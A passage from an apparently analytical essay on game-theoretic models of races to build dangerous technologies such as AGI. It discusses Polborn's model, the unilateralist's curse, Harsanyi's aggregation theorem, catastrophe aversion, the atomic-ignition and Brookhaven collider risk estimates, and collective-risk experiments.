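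Stafford and colleagues assume that e is below 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude higher values, though they acknowledge that some teams might hate each other enough to have them.

### Why the most reckless player decides

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players can value victory differently, but they still behave identically. Each of N players chooses the power level of its technology, and looser restrictions give player i a higher level xᵢ. If any player reaches an unknown critical level, everyone suffers the catastrophe. The probability that the critical level is x or lower is F(x), so the probability of catastrophe is F(x_max), where x_max is the highest level that any player chooses.

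If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. Player i wins with probability xᵢ^α divided by the sum of every player's x^α. The number α measures how decisive an advantage is. Against a single rival, a player with 10% more power wins 57% of the time if α is 3, and 95% of the time if α is 30. The catastrophe has a utility of −1 for everyone, defeat has a utility of 0, and victory is worth πᵢ to player i. Her expected utility is

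Uᵢ = [1 − F(x_max)] × (xᵢ^α / Σ xⱼ^α) × πᵢ − F(x_max).

The −1 for the catastrophe is again a choice of scale, and the players differ only in πᵢ. A player with π = 0.1 would accept up to a 9.1% risk of catastrophe to turn certain defeat into victory, so her enmity in the earlier sense is 0.091. In general, e = π/(1 + π).

A player who has chosen a lower level than another can win more often by raising hers to match, and this adds no danger because x_max stays the same. She will do so as long as she values victory at all. In any pure-strategy equilibrium, all the players therefore choose the same level, whatever their values.

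When all players choose the same level, nobody wants to go lower, since that would reduce her chance of winning without making anyone safer. Any player who went higher would gain the same extra chance of victory and add the same danger, so the one who values victory most is the most tempted. If she is content to stay, the others are too. The level therefore depends on her π alone. Everyone choosing the highest possible level is also always an equilibrium, but Polborn follows an earlier argument that players in such games would naturally coordinate on the safest equilibrium.

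For the player with the highest valuation, π_N, a common level x can be an equilibrium only if

[(N − 1)/N²] × α × π_N / (1 + π_N/N) ≤ survival elasticity at x.

The survival elasticity is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by 1%. The left side is larger when the prize is more valuable or an advantage is more decisive. In Polborn's worked example, the probability of catastrophe p rises in proportion to x, so the survival elasticity is p/(1 − p). We can then solve for the smallest p that meets the condition. With π_N = 0.1, this gives:

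| Players | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 35.4% |

When α = 30, two evenly matched players with π = 0.1 each have an expected utility of −0.39. Certain defeat is worth 0, so each would be far better off losing to a careful rival. But neither can make its rival careful by holding back.

The condition is necessary but not always sufficient, because it rules out only small increases in x. With two players, this makes no difference to the example. With four players and α = 30, each player has only a one-in-four chance of winning, and a 5% jump in power would raise that chance to 59%. At a common risk of 35.4%, the jump is worth making. If we rule out large increases as well, the lowest risk that four players can sustain is about 39% when α is 30 and 5.3% when α is 3, which is still lower than with two players in both cases.

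Armstrong and colleagues usually find the opposite, that teams take more risk when they have more rivals. When teams in their model don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, cutting safety by a given amount raises a team's chance of winning equally, however many rivals it has. But with more rivals, the team is less likely to win and so less likely to cause a disaster. In Polborn's model, the most powerful technology endangers everyone even if its owner loses the contest. A player who chooses a more powerful technology therefore bears the full added risk of death however many rivals there are, while a small lead is less likely to decide the contest when there are more rivals.

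### How a shared value misleads

Suppose one of two players has π = 0.1 and the other has π = 0.01. When α is 3, the risk is 6.7%, the same as if both had 0.1. A modeller who gave both players the average, 0.055, would get 3.9%, and one who interviewed only the cautious player and assumed that the other was similar would get 0.7%.

The players choose the same level of power, so an observer could easily conclude, mistakenly, that they have the same values. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton initially thought that Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending human life. Polborn treats this view as π = 0. Someone who held it would have no reason to match a bolder rival, but refusing wouldn't reduce the danger.

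This is the strongest case against assuming a shared value, but it depends on two features of the model. First, players spend no money to raise x. If they did, Polborn notes, players who cared much less about winning might stay below the leaders. Second, only the highest x creates danger. If each project added its own risk, as in one of Conitzer's examples, a cautious player could make everyone safer by holding back, and the other players' values would matter too.

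Modellers often defend equal payoffs as a neutral starting point, because assuming that one side is bolder would be arbitrary without evidence. Equal payoffs also help isolate the effect of competition, as in Fudenberg and Koh's race between two identical firms.

To stay neutral about which player is bolder, a modeller has to consider the same range of values of π for each player, but doesn't have to assume that the players are equally bold. Suppose each player is equally likely to have π = 0.1 or π = 0.01, and the players know each other's values. The probability that at least one player has the higher value is then 75% with two players and 94% with four. With two players and α = 3, the average risk is 5.2%, compared with 3.9% if both have the average value. In Polborn's model, a modeller can still use one value for everyone if it is the most reckless player's.

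### One common objective

If everyone had the same objective, enmity would be zero. Scientists who all want their work to benefit humanity may roughly share an objective, and many people who build dangerous technology say they want this too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such people would still act too often.

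In one model, any one of several agents can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing the recipe for a dangerous virus. Each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm. Nobody knows the action's true value, so each agent estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above 0. The errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

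If the true value is −1, a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. But one agent is enough to trigger the action, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member of the group. With four agents, somebody acts about 50% of the time, and with twenty, 97%. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the object is worth.

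The same thing can happen in the race game. Suppose that the true risk of catastrophe is 20% and every player has a q* of 10%, so nobody should build alone. If each player has an independent one-in-five chance of estimating the risk at below 10%, then at least one of two players would build alone 36% of the time, and at least one of ten would do so 89% of the time. Here the player who least expects a disaster determines the danger, whereas in Polborn's model it is the player who most wants to win. Real players differ in both their values and their estimates of the risk, so assuming that they share the same values removes only one source of recklessness.

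The physicist Joseph Rotblat may have been an example. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether he was wrong to speak.

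The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse, blocking an agreement that should pass. If a treaty needs five signatures and its true value is +1, each government will wrongly reject it 16% of the time, so it fails 58% of the time. Five governments with the same objective could therefore be too likely both to build and to reject a pause.

### Avoiding the curse

Agents who understand the problem can largely avoid it. An agent's decision matters only if all the others hold back, and their restraint is evidence that the action is a bad idea. She should therefore ask what the action would be worth if hers were the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the resulting thresholds when the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two agents, each should act only if her initial estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above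 1. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* accordingly criticises the belief that the curse affects agents regardless of how they reason.

These thresholds require each agent to know how many others there are, how accurate their estimates are, and that they are using the same rule. A majority vote is easier to use. If five agents vote, an action worth −1 goes ahead only 3% of the time, compared with 58% if each acts independently. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen agent decide for everyone would reduce the 58% to 16%. But the agents have to obey the vote, and one who is sure that the others are mistaken will be tempted not to.

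Deferring to the group leads to a worse outcome when the dissenter is right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly support their advice to defer. Daniel Ellsberg, who used critical risks in his work on nuclear deterrence, later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought this would do harm, so a vote among them would have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have deferred too much for other reasons. The second reply is less convincing for races, where the wish to win already pushes players towards acting.

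Players with a common objective also need to know what that objective is. If it is the sum of everyone's utilities, somebody has to put those utilities on one scale, and setting every player's utility for the catastrophe to 0 doesn't do this.

### Regulating a firm with different attitudes to risk

A regulator and a firm can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how far to develop a technology. In one example from *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), a firm develops a technology that may turn out to be beneficial or harmful, and the regulator is more risk-averse than the firm. If we set the example's scale of harm at 1 and the regulator's extra risk aversion at 0.5, and both players are 90% sure that the technology is beneficial, the firm wants to develop it to a level of 2.2 and the regulator to only 0.76. If the model gave them the same utility function,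 they would want the same level and there would be no reason to regulate.

The regulator also can't see what the firm learns about the technology as it develops it. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on development do best in the worst case, whatever the firm might learn. The fee is the same however far the firm goes, so it doesn't distort the decision to stop. If bad news persuades the firm to stop early, the more cautious regulator would want to stop as well. The limit is for mildly good news, which would persuade the firm to continue but wouldn't persuade the regulator. Without a hard limit, a tax that rises steadily with development can leave the regulator with an arbitrarily bad outcome in the worst case.

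A fixed fee and a hard limit are still the best policy if the regulator knows only a range of possible utility functions for the firm, although the right fee and limit depend on that range. The regulator does need to know that the firm always wants at least as much development as the regulator would want with the same beliefs.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends this to a technology that people also learn about by waiting. The firm's utility can be any increasing convex function of society's, which makes the firm less risk-averse than society. The policy that does best in the worst case is a limit on how fast the firm can scale up, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. The regulator sets the limit at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, so it doesn't need to know the firm's utility function. If the firm goes more slowly than the limit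 allows, it must see some value in waiting, and society, being more cautious, would see at least as much.

Both results fail if the firm is the more cautious party, for example because its managers would go to prison after an accident even if society considered the risk acceptable. The models also contain only one firm. A government that limits its own developers may still face a rival country with a higher π or a lower estimate of the danger, and it cannot limit that country's developers.

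## Adding up utilities across players to judge a race

We can find the equilibria of a race, and sometimes say that it is too fast, without comparing one player's utilities with another's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players would rather pause together, so the race is worse for everyone in the game. But if one player gains from the race and the other loses, anyone who judges it on behalf of both has to weigh the gain against the loss. Economists call this imaginary judge a social planner.

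### Tripling one player's utilities

Suppose victory is worth 30 to country A, defeat −12 and catastrophe −270. For country B the numbers are 10, −4 and −270. The risk of catastrophe is 2%, which is below the critical probability of both countries (10% for A and 3.6% for B), so both build. A prefers this race to mutual pausing, but B doesn't. A planner who could make both countries pause, and who decides by adding up their utilities, would let the race go on, but she would stop it if all of B's utilities were multiplied by 3.

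| | A | B | Total | B tripled | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | 3.42 | −2.46 | 0.96 | −7.38 | −3.96 |

Building still beats pausing for B whatever A does, because tripling B's utilities triples both sides of every comparison. But the planner changes her mind if B's utilities are multiplied by any factor above about 1.4.

B's behaviour fits both sets of numbers equally well. With the original numbers, the catastrophe is equally bad for both countries and victory matters three times as much to A. With the tripled numbers, victory is equally good for both and the catastrophe is three times as bad for B. B accepts less risk than A, but we can't tell from its choices whether it cares less about winning than A does or more about avoiding the catastrophe.

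### Harsanyi's theorem

It isn't obvious that a planner should add utilities. She could instead multiply them, as Nash's bargaining rule does, or consider only the worst-off player. Harsanyi argued for adding them in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Mongin and Pivato (2016) credit this paper and one from 1953 with opening the way to a theory of social welfare under uncertainty.

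Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the planner's do too. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. Later versions usually add that if everyone prefers one lottery, the planner does too. These assumptions imply that the planner ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

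To see why, suppose one policy gives country A a utility of 6 and country B 0, and another gives B 6 and A 0. A coin toss between the two policies is worth 3 to each country, so both are indifferent between the toss and a policy that gives each of them 3 for certain. By the unanimity premise, the planner is indifferent too. But she also obeys the axioms, so she values the toss, and therefore the equal policy, at the average of her values for the two unequal policies. If she valued the equal policy more for being equal, she would break one of the premises. Similar reasoning with other numbers and odds rules out everything except a weighted sum.

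The premises don't fix the weights. If B's utilities are tripled, a planner can cut their weight from 1 to one third and rank every policy as before. The theorem is therefore consistent with allowing the race and with stopping it. The forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares the weights to an election in which "some people's votes count more than others". Harsanyi knew that his premises left the weights open unless there was some objective way to compare people's utilities.

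The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. In the earlier race game with W = 10, L = −4, D = 90 and a 5% risk, if each country thinks it is 70% likely to finish first, each expects 1.01 from the race and prefers it to mutual pausing. They can't both be right. Under any shared estimate of who will win, their expected payoffs add up to −3.3, so at least one of them would want to pause. Economists call their agreement to race spurious unanimity, and a planner has little reason to respect it.

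### Comparing one person with another

Harsanyi thought we could compare utilities by imagining ourselves in other people's places, with their tastes and upbringing as well as their circumstances. He argued that two people with the same biology and history would react in the same way, so differences between people must have causes that we could in principle discover. If two people are alike in everything we can observe, it would be arbitrary to suppose that one feels everything ten times as strongly. Stigler and Becker later made a similar assumption about tastes, but to explain behaviour rather than to compare well-being.

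Death in a catastrophe is much the same event for a citizen of A and a citizen of B. If the countries have equal populations, Harsanyi's argument supports giving the catastrophe the same value for both, as in the original numbers. If B has three times as many people, the tripled numbers are more natural. It is less clear how to apply the argument to leaders. How much a ruler would lose by coming second depends on ambitions that we can't observe well and that may differ between rulers.

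Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends them, partly with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who used the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a unit. We might be able to count these units for a headache or a holiday, but it is hard to see how we would count them for a small risk of extinction, which most people don't feel at all.

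### Is the sum a sum of well-being?

Even with the weights settled, the planner may not be a utilitarian in the usual sense. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, but Harsanyi's planner adds von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices among lotteries. Suppose everyone is cautious and ranks lotteries by the average square root of their own well-being. One policy gives two people well-being of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. A utilitarian chooses the first policy because it gives more total well-being, 100 against 72. Harsanyi's planner chooses the second because it gives a higher sum of utilities, 12 against 10.

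Amartya Sen's core objection was that Harsanyi proved that we can write the planner's preferences as a weighted sum of people's utilities, but not that the terms of the sum measure how well anyone's life goes. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that Sen regarded the result as "primarily a representation theorem". Weymark (1991) developed the objection further in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Sen also wanted the weights to stay the same whatever people's utilities were. Harsanyi's proof takes one fixed set of preferences, so the weights could change if somebody's preferences did. Mongin (1994) responded with a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of preferences at once.

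Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" ever had a precise numerical meaning of its own. If it didn't, critics cannot object that utilities measure the wrong quantity. In the example, we would have no independent way to know that the cautious person's well-being was 100 rather than 10. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but does not think it is enough to justify Harsanyi's conclusion.

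Greaves's defence is reasonable for ordinary choices, where we have little evidence besides people's preferences. But it makes the verdict on a race depend on how players feel about gambling. If B's government refuses risks because it dislikes gambling as such, Harsanyi's planner will take that dislike into account, and it isn't clear that she should when millions of other people's lives are at stake.

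### Tan's planner

Tan uses a planner to show that states deploy AGI too early. She adds the leader's payoff to the follower's. Since both suffer the catastrophe, its cost D appears twice, and she deploys only if the value of a safe system is above

(I + 2qD) / (1 − q).

The follower's share of the prize doesn't affect this threshold, because the planner doesn't care who gets the money. In the earlier example, with a deployment cost of 10, a 20% risk and D at 100, the planner waits until a safe system is worth 62.5. States in a race deploy at 12.5, and a state without a rival would deploy at 37.5. Suppose a state without a rival has a system worth 50 if safe. It expects to gain 10 by deploying, but the other state expects to lose 20, so the planner would stop it. If safety research cut the risk to 5%, the planner's threshold would fall to 21 and the racing states' threshold to 10.5.

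Tan wants the leader to face a liability of 2D, which would raise its threshold to the planner's. We ordinarily charge a polluter only for the harm it does to others, which here is D, because its own losses already give it a reason to be careful. In the race, the leader expects to suffer its own loss even if it holds back, so that loss doesn't restrain it, and the charge has to cover both its own loss and the harm to others.

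The figure 2D is a sum of money, and Harsanyi's theorem supports adding money only if both states are risk-neutral and a dollar matters equally to each. Suppose a dollar matters three times as much in the poorer state. The planner's threshold is then 112.5 if the richer state deploys, but only about 46 if the poorer one does, because the prize then goes to the state where money matters more. Both states would still deploy at 12.5. Tan assumes that D is the same for both players and leaves different values to future research. The formula could easily include different values, since the planner would use the sum of the two losses, but finding out those values would be much harder.

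### Sharing a risk and dying together

Tan's planner cares about the expected loss, not about how many people die at once. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral in the same way, because it multiplies the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life. Many people think a society should be averse to catastrophes as such, and prefer a steady number of deaths to a gamble with the same average. Many also think it should share risks equally, which can conflict with avoiding catastrophes.

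The table shows four ways to impose an average of one death on two people, Ann and Ben.

| | Ann's risk | Ben's risk | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is chosen | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One toss picks the victim | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A separate toss for each | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| One toss for both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A planner who wants to share the risk might prefer separate tosses to choosing Ann. If she judges policies only by the number of deaths, she then prefers a gamble between none, one and two deaths to one certain death. This makes her risk-prone over deaths, which is the opposite of catastrophe-averse. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that any utility function over the number of deaths that favours equal risks is risk-prone.

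The conflict arises because, when two risks are independent, the chance that both people die is the product of their individual risks. For a fixed sum of risks, that product is largest when the risks are equal. Risks of 40% and 10% give a 4% chance that both die, while two risks of 25% give 6.25%. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined six conditions for equity between two people and worked out which ones a planner can satisfy together.

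### Fair chances and fair results

If one coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben dies, they share the risk and can't both die. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used a similar choice to argue against Harsanyi. A planner who values both lives equally and obeys the axioms is indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing Ann to die, because exactly one person dies either way. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gave both people a fair chance. If he was right, the planner should reject the independence axiom, because a lottery between two equally good outcomes can be better than either outcome.

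One difficulty is that once the coin has picked Ann, the planner is about to impose a certain death on her, and might seem to have the same reason as before to toss a coin. The planner can reply that Ann has already had her chance, but that means judging policies partly by what could have happened, as well as by what will happen from now on.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey replied to Diamond in 2010 that fairness should depend on how people end up. For each final outcome, his planner finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. Say life is worth 1 and death 0, and that one survivor out of two is as good as giving both people 0.25. Choosing Ann and tossing a coin to pick the victim are both worth 0.25, because one person always ends up worse off than the other. A single toss that decides whether both live or both die is worth 0.5, because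 Ann and Ben always end up equal. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, describe this rule as accepting of catastrophes.

Fleurbaey's planner violates the unanimity premise. She would rather give Ann and Ben a 40% chance of surviving together than toss a coin to decide which of them dies, even though the toss gives each of them a 50% chance of survival. Fleurbaey defends this by arguing that people agree beforehand only because they don't know who will lose, whereas the planner knows that somebody will. This is a good reason to discount some agreements, but it is harder to accept when discounting them lowers everyone's chance of survival.

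Whether it is worse for people to die together also depends on whom they leave behind. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should take the same plane, because each person's risk is the same as on separate planes and nobody is likely to survive alone. The American president and vice president, by contrast, travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive. Extinction leaves no survivors to grieve or to need a government, so Fleurbaey's reason for accepting a common fate applies to it more strongly than to any other disaster. Someone who finds extinction especially bad is probably thinking of future generations.

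The strength of the aversion matters as well. A planner who counts harm as the number of deaths raised to the power 1.5 treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as about three times as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. In Jones's model, the two are equally bad. Surveys give limited support for the planner's view. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, found that most people preferred one certain death to exposing everyone in a group to a small independent risk. However, Rheinberger and Treich find more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it.

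### When risks depend on one another

Keeney assumed that individual risks are independent, which is rarely true of disasters. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) drops this assumption. In one of its examples, two people start with independent risks of dying of 50% and 25%, and a policy changes both risks to 37.5%. The policy can raise or lower the chance that both die, depending on how it connects the two risks.

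| | Neither dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After, if they never die together | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| After, if the risks are slightly opposed | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After, if they always die together | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

If the policy keeps the two people from dying together, it makes the risk both more equal and less catastrophic, so Keeney's conflict disappears. Bernard and her co-authors prove that the conflict remains whenever the correlation between the two risks stays the same or rises. In this example, the correlation only has to fall from 0 to below about −0.07 for the policy to achieve both aims. With more than two people, we can't work out the effect from pairwise correlations.

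Bernard and colleagues also describe a technology that would make matters worse. A better car navigation system could even out the risks between good and bad drivers, but a software fault might make all the cars crash on the same day.

The same issue arises if two countries can either build separate AI systems or share one. Suppose any system has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the countries that use it, and separate systems fail independently. Each citizen's risk is 10% either way, but the chance that both populations die is 1% with separate systems and 10% with a shared one. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers separate systems, Fleurbaey's planner prefers the shared one, and a planner who counts only expected deaths is indifferent.

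In the race game, by contrast, a single failure kills everyone regardless of who caused it. The players' risks are equal and perfectly correlated, so they cannot be shared more fairly, and only a lower probability of catastrophe would help.

### People outside the game

Tan's planner counts only two states, but a global catastrophe would also ruin the rest of the world. If ten countries each stand to lose 100, the expected loss in the earlier example rises from 40 to 200, and the planner's threshold rises from 62.5 to 262.5. The other eight countries might also gain from a safe system. If each gained a fifth of the system's value to the two racing states, the threshold would fall to about 101, so a planner who counted the bystanders' losses but not their gains would be too cautious.

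Future people are harder to include because Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed list of people who each rank every lottery, and the catastrophe determines whether future people exist at all. Some philosophers think that a person who is never born has lost nothing. On that view, the planner's threshold would not change. Others count every life that extinction prevents as a loss. If those lives added ten times the present population's loss, and we ignored what future people might gain from a safe system, the threshold for ten countries would be about 2,760.

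Richard Posner, an American judge, tried to put a price on human extinction in the year 2100. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he raised the usual value of a life to $28 million to reflect the horror of the event, then multiplied it by 12 billion people to get $336 quadrillion. Applying a value meant for small risks to extinction is already a problem, and his total also leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

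With any of these additions, the racing states still deploy at 12.5, because neither state's payoff includes losses to bystanders or future people. To raise a state's threshold to the planner's, Tan's liability would have to cover everyone's loss. With ten countries and no gains to bystanders, it would be 1,000 instead of 200.

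## Evidence on how people, firms and states treat catastrophic risk

Almost nobody has had to say in advance what risk of ending the world they would accept, but the physicists who built the atomic bomb came close. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton supposedly set the acceptable risk at no more than three in a million. That limit is probably the best-known answer to the standard gamble in the race game, but it is doubtful that he ever applied it.

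### Limits that scientists set

In a 1956 memoir that Polborn quotes, Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery "than to run a chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind". He also wrote that the bombs must never be made unless calculations reliably showed that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Much like the people who refused the pill, he wanted proof of safety, so his q* would be 0.

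The number appeared three years later in a magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been above about three in a million, and it was slightly lower. She paraphrased him on this point, but in the same article she quoted him as preferring Nazi slavery to taking the chance at all, which is inconsistent with accepting a small chance. Richard Rhodes's later history of the bomb repeats Buck's sentences almost word for word, so it isn't independent evidence.

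It is hard to see what calculation could have produced the figure. In a 1946 report, three of the project's scientists found that hot air would always lose energy through radiation faster than fusion supplied it. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the report contains no probability of catastrophe and no information from which to calculate one.

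Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, gave two conflicting explanations of the figure. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton did give the figure, because Compton never corrected Buck. That silence is weak evidence, since Compton died in 1962 and the article had caused no controversy for him to answer. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of what Buck reported.

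Taken at face value, a limit of three in a million implies that D/W is about 333,000. This assumes that refusing to build the bomb would have preserved the status quo, but Compton feared a German victory. If the alternative was defeat, his limit would be a measure of enmity, (W − L)/(W + D). If defeat was also as bad as victory was good, D/W doubles to about 667,000. And if he expected Germany to explode a bomb anyway, refusing would not have removed the danger, so we could learn very little about D from his decision.

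We can't learn much from what the other physicists did either. Soon after the war, Time reported Bethe telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and he later said that it had never been possible. He told Horgan that the danger didn't cross his mind during the first test. Someone who puts q at 0 will go ahead however large D is. Polborn thinks 1% would have been a more realistic estimate, because the physicists could have been using the wrong theory. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, for example, a hydrogen bomb exploded with 2.5 times the expected force because its designers had treated one of its ingredients, lithium-7, as nearly inert. Going ahead despite a 1% risk would imply that D/W was below 99, but only for a physicist who believed the risk was that high.

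A better-documented case is the particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Around 1999, two groups of physicists considered whether it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn the earth into strange matter. Both groups had theoretical reasons to dismiss the idea. They also calculated upper bounds on the risk, using the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the moon or the stars. Kent recounts that one group first said bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the comment after he criticised it. The other group called a bound of 1 in 50 million safe.

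Kent multiplied the bounds on the risk by the world's population. Even a bound of 1 in 50 million allows for 120 expected deaths. He calculated that the risk should be no more than about 1 in 10^15 a year to match official policy on radiation, even if future generations are ignored.

One would expect a much lower limit on risk for the collider than for Compton's project, because the collider offered knowledge while the project offered victory in a world war. Yet the collider bound of 1 in 10,000 is 33 times Compton's figure. Kent suspects that the physicists were confused when they wrote the comment, and I think he is right, because they gave it up so quickly. If so, we shouldn't treat such remarks as measurements of D. Luce and Raiffa had already found that people gave inconsistent answers about much more familiar gambles.

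### Losing money together

Laboratory experiments replace extinction with a loss of money that everyone in a group suffers. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group paid in at least €120 in total, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all lost what they had left with a probability they knew from the start. Ten groups played at each of three probabilities.

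| Chance of loss if the group fails | Groups that reached €120 | Each player's average if everyone pays half | Each player's average if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

People do respond to the size of the risk, but their attitudes to risk can't explain the middle row. A risk-averse player should prefer a certain €20 to an even chance of €40 or nothing, and most people in experiments are risk-averse about sums like these. If all six players felt this way, the game was a Stag Hunt, yet nine groups out of ten failed. At 90%, the failing groups collected about €113 on average, so they fell about €7 short and faced a 90% risk of losing everything they had left. They seem to have disliked the prospect of loss but lacked confidence in one another.

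At a 10% risk of loss, a risk-neutral group should pay nothing. A player who treats the €40 as her whole wealth prefers a certain €20 only if her gamma is above 0.85. Yet these groups contributed more than half of the target on average, and the money was wasted because they missed it. A model with money payoffs and a single gamma doesn't explain these contributions.

Later experiments support the explanation based on trust. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) used the same target and a 50% risk, but fixed the contributions in the opening rounds. Five of ten groups succeeded when players started with equal money, and two of ten when some started with less than others. When players could announce what they intended to give, those numbers rose to seven and six. The stakes and the risk were about the same throughout, so the announcements probably worked by changing what players expected from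 one another.

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty about the threshold for a catastrophe affects cooperation to prevent it. Each group had ten players, who could each contribute up to 20 chips. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Most groups reached this threshold. Groups also did well when the loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

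This is because the game is a Stag Hunt when the threshold is known and a Prisoner's Dilemma when it is uncertain. With a known threshold, a player who expects the others to give 15 chips each can prevent the €15 loss by giving 15 herself, which costs €6. With an uncertain threshold, once the group has given 100 chips, each further chip cuts the risk of the loss by one percentage point. The lower risk is worth 15 cents to the player who gives the chip, and the chip pays her another 5 cents, but it costs her €1. She therefore does better to keep it, although the group as a whole gains €2 when she gives it.

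By the same arithmetic, an extra chip becomes worth €1 when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg reported in 2014 that groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. A player would also give the extra chip with the wide range if they minded losing €15 as much as an ordinary loss of €95. Nobody minds losing €15 that much, but someone might mind extinction that much compared with the cost of slowing down. This is a reason not to treat the laboratory collapse as a forecast for AI, even though Fudenberg and Koh describe the disaster in their model as equivalent to crossing an unknown threshold.

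People's willingness to prevent a loss also depends on who would suffer it. In a version of the game described in the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, players again started with €40, and each member of a group that donated more than half of its money earned a further €45. Of 11 groups, 7 succeeded when the €45 was paid the next day. Only 4 did when it was paid seven weeks later, and none did when it was spent on planting trees, which would mainly benefit later generations. These students gave much less weight to a loss to strangers in the future than to the same loss to themselves, which is hard to reconcile with models in which everyone shares the goal of benefiting humanity.

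Governments also differ from students in that they act for other people. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. When players elected representatives, they tended to choose selfish ones, and fairer players made up most of the shortfall. Milinski told Inter Press Service that cooperation also falls as groups get larger, and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated.

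### Caution in matching-pennies games

Caution and trust both affect what players do in the experiments on shared losses. Matching-pennies games help isolate caution because one player gains when their choices match and the other gains when they differ, so neither has reason to trust the other. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, gave each player a safe action that paid 200 or 160 and a risky one that paid 370 or 10. Six groups of 10 to 12 students played ten rounds with changing partners.

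If both players were risk-neutral, the column player would take the risky action 53% of the time in equilibrium. The students in that role took it 35% of the time and preferred the safe action in all six sessions. With gamma at 0.44, the equilibrium figure falls to 37%, close to the observed 35%.

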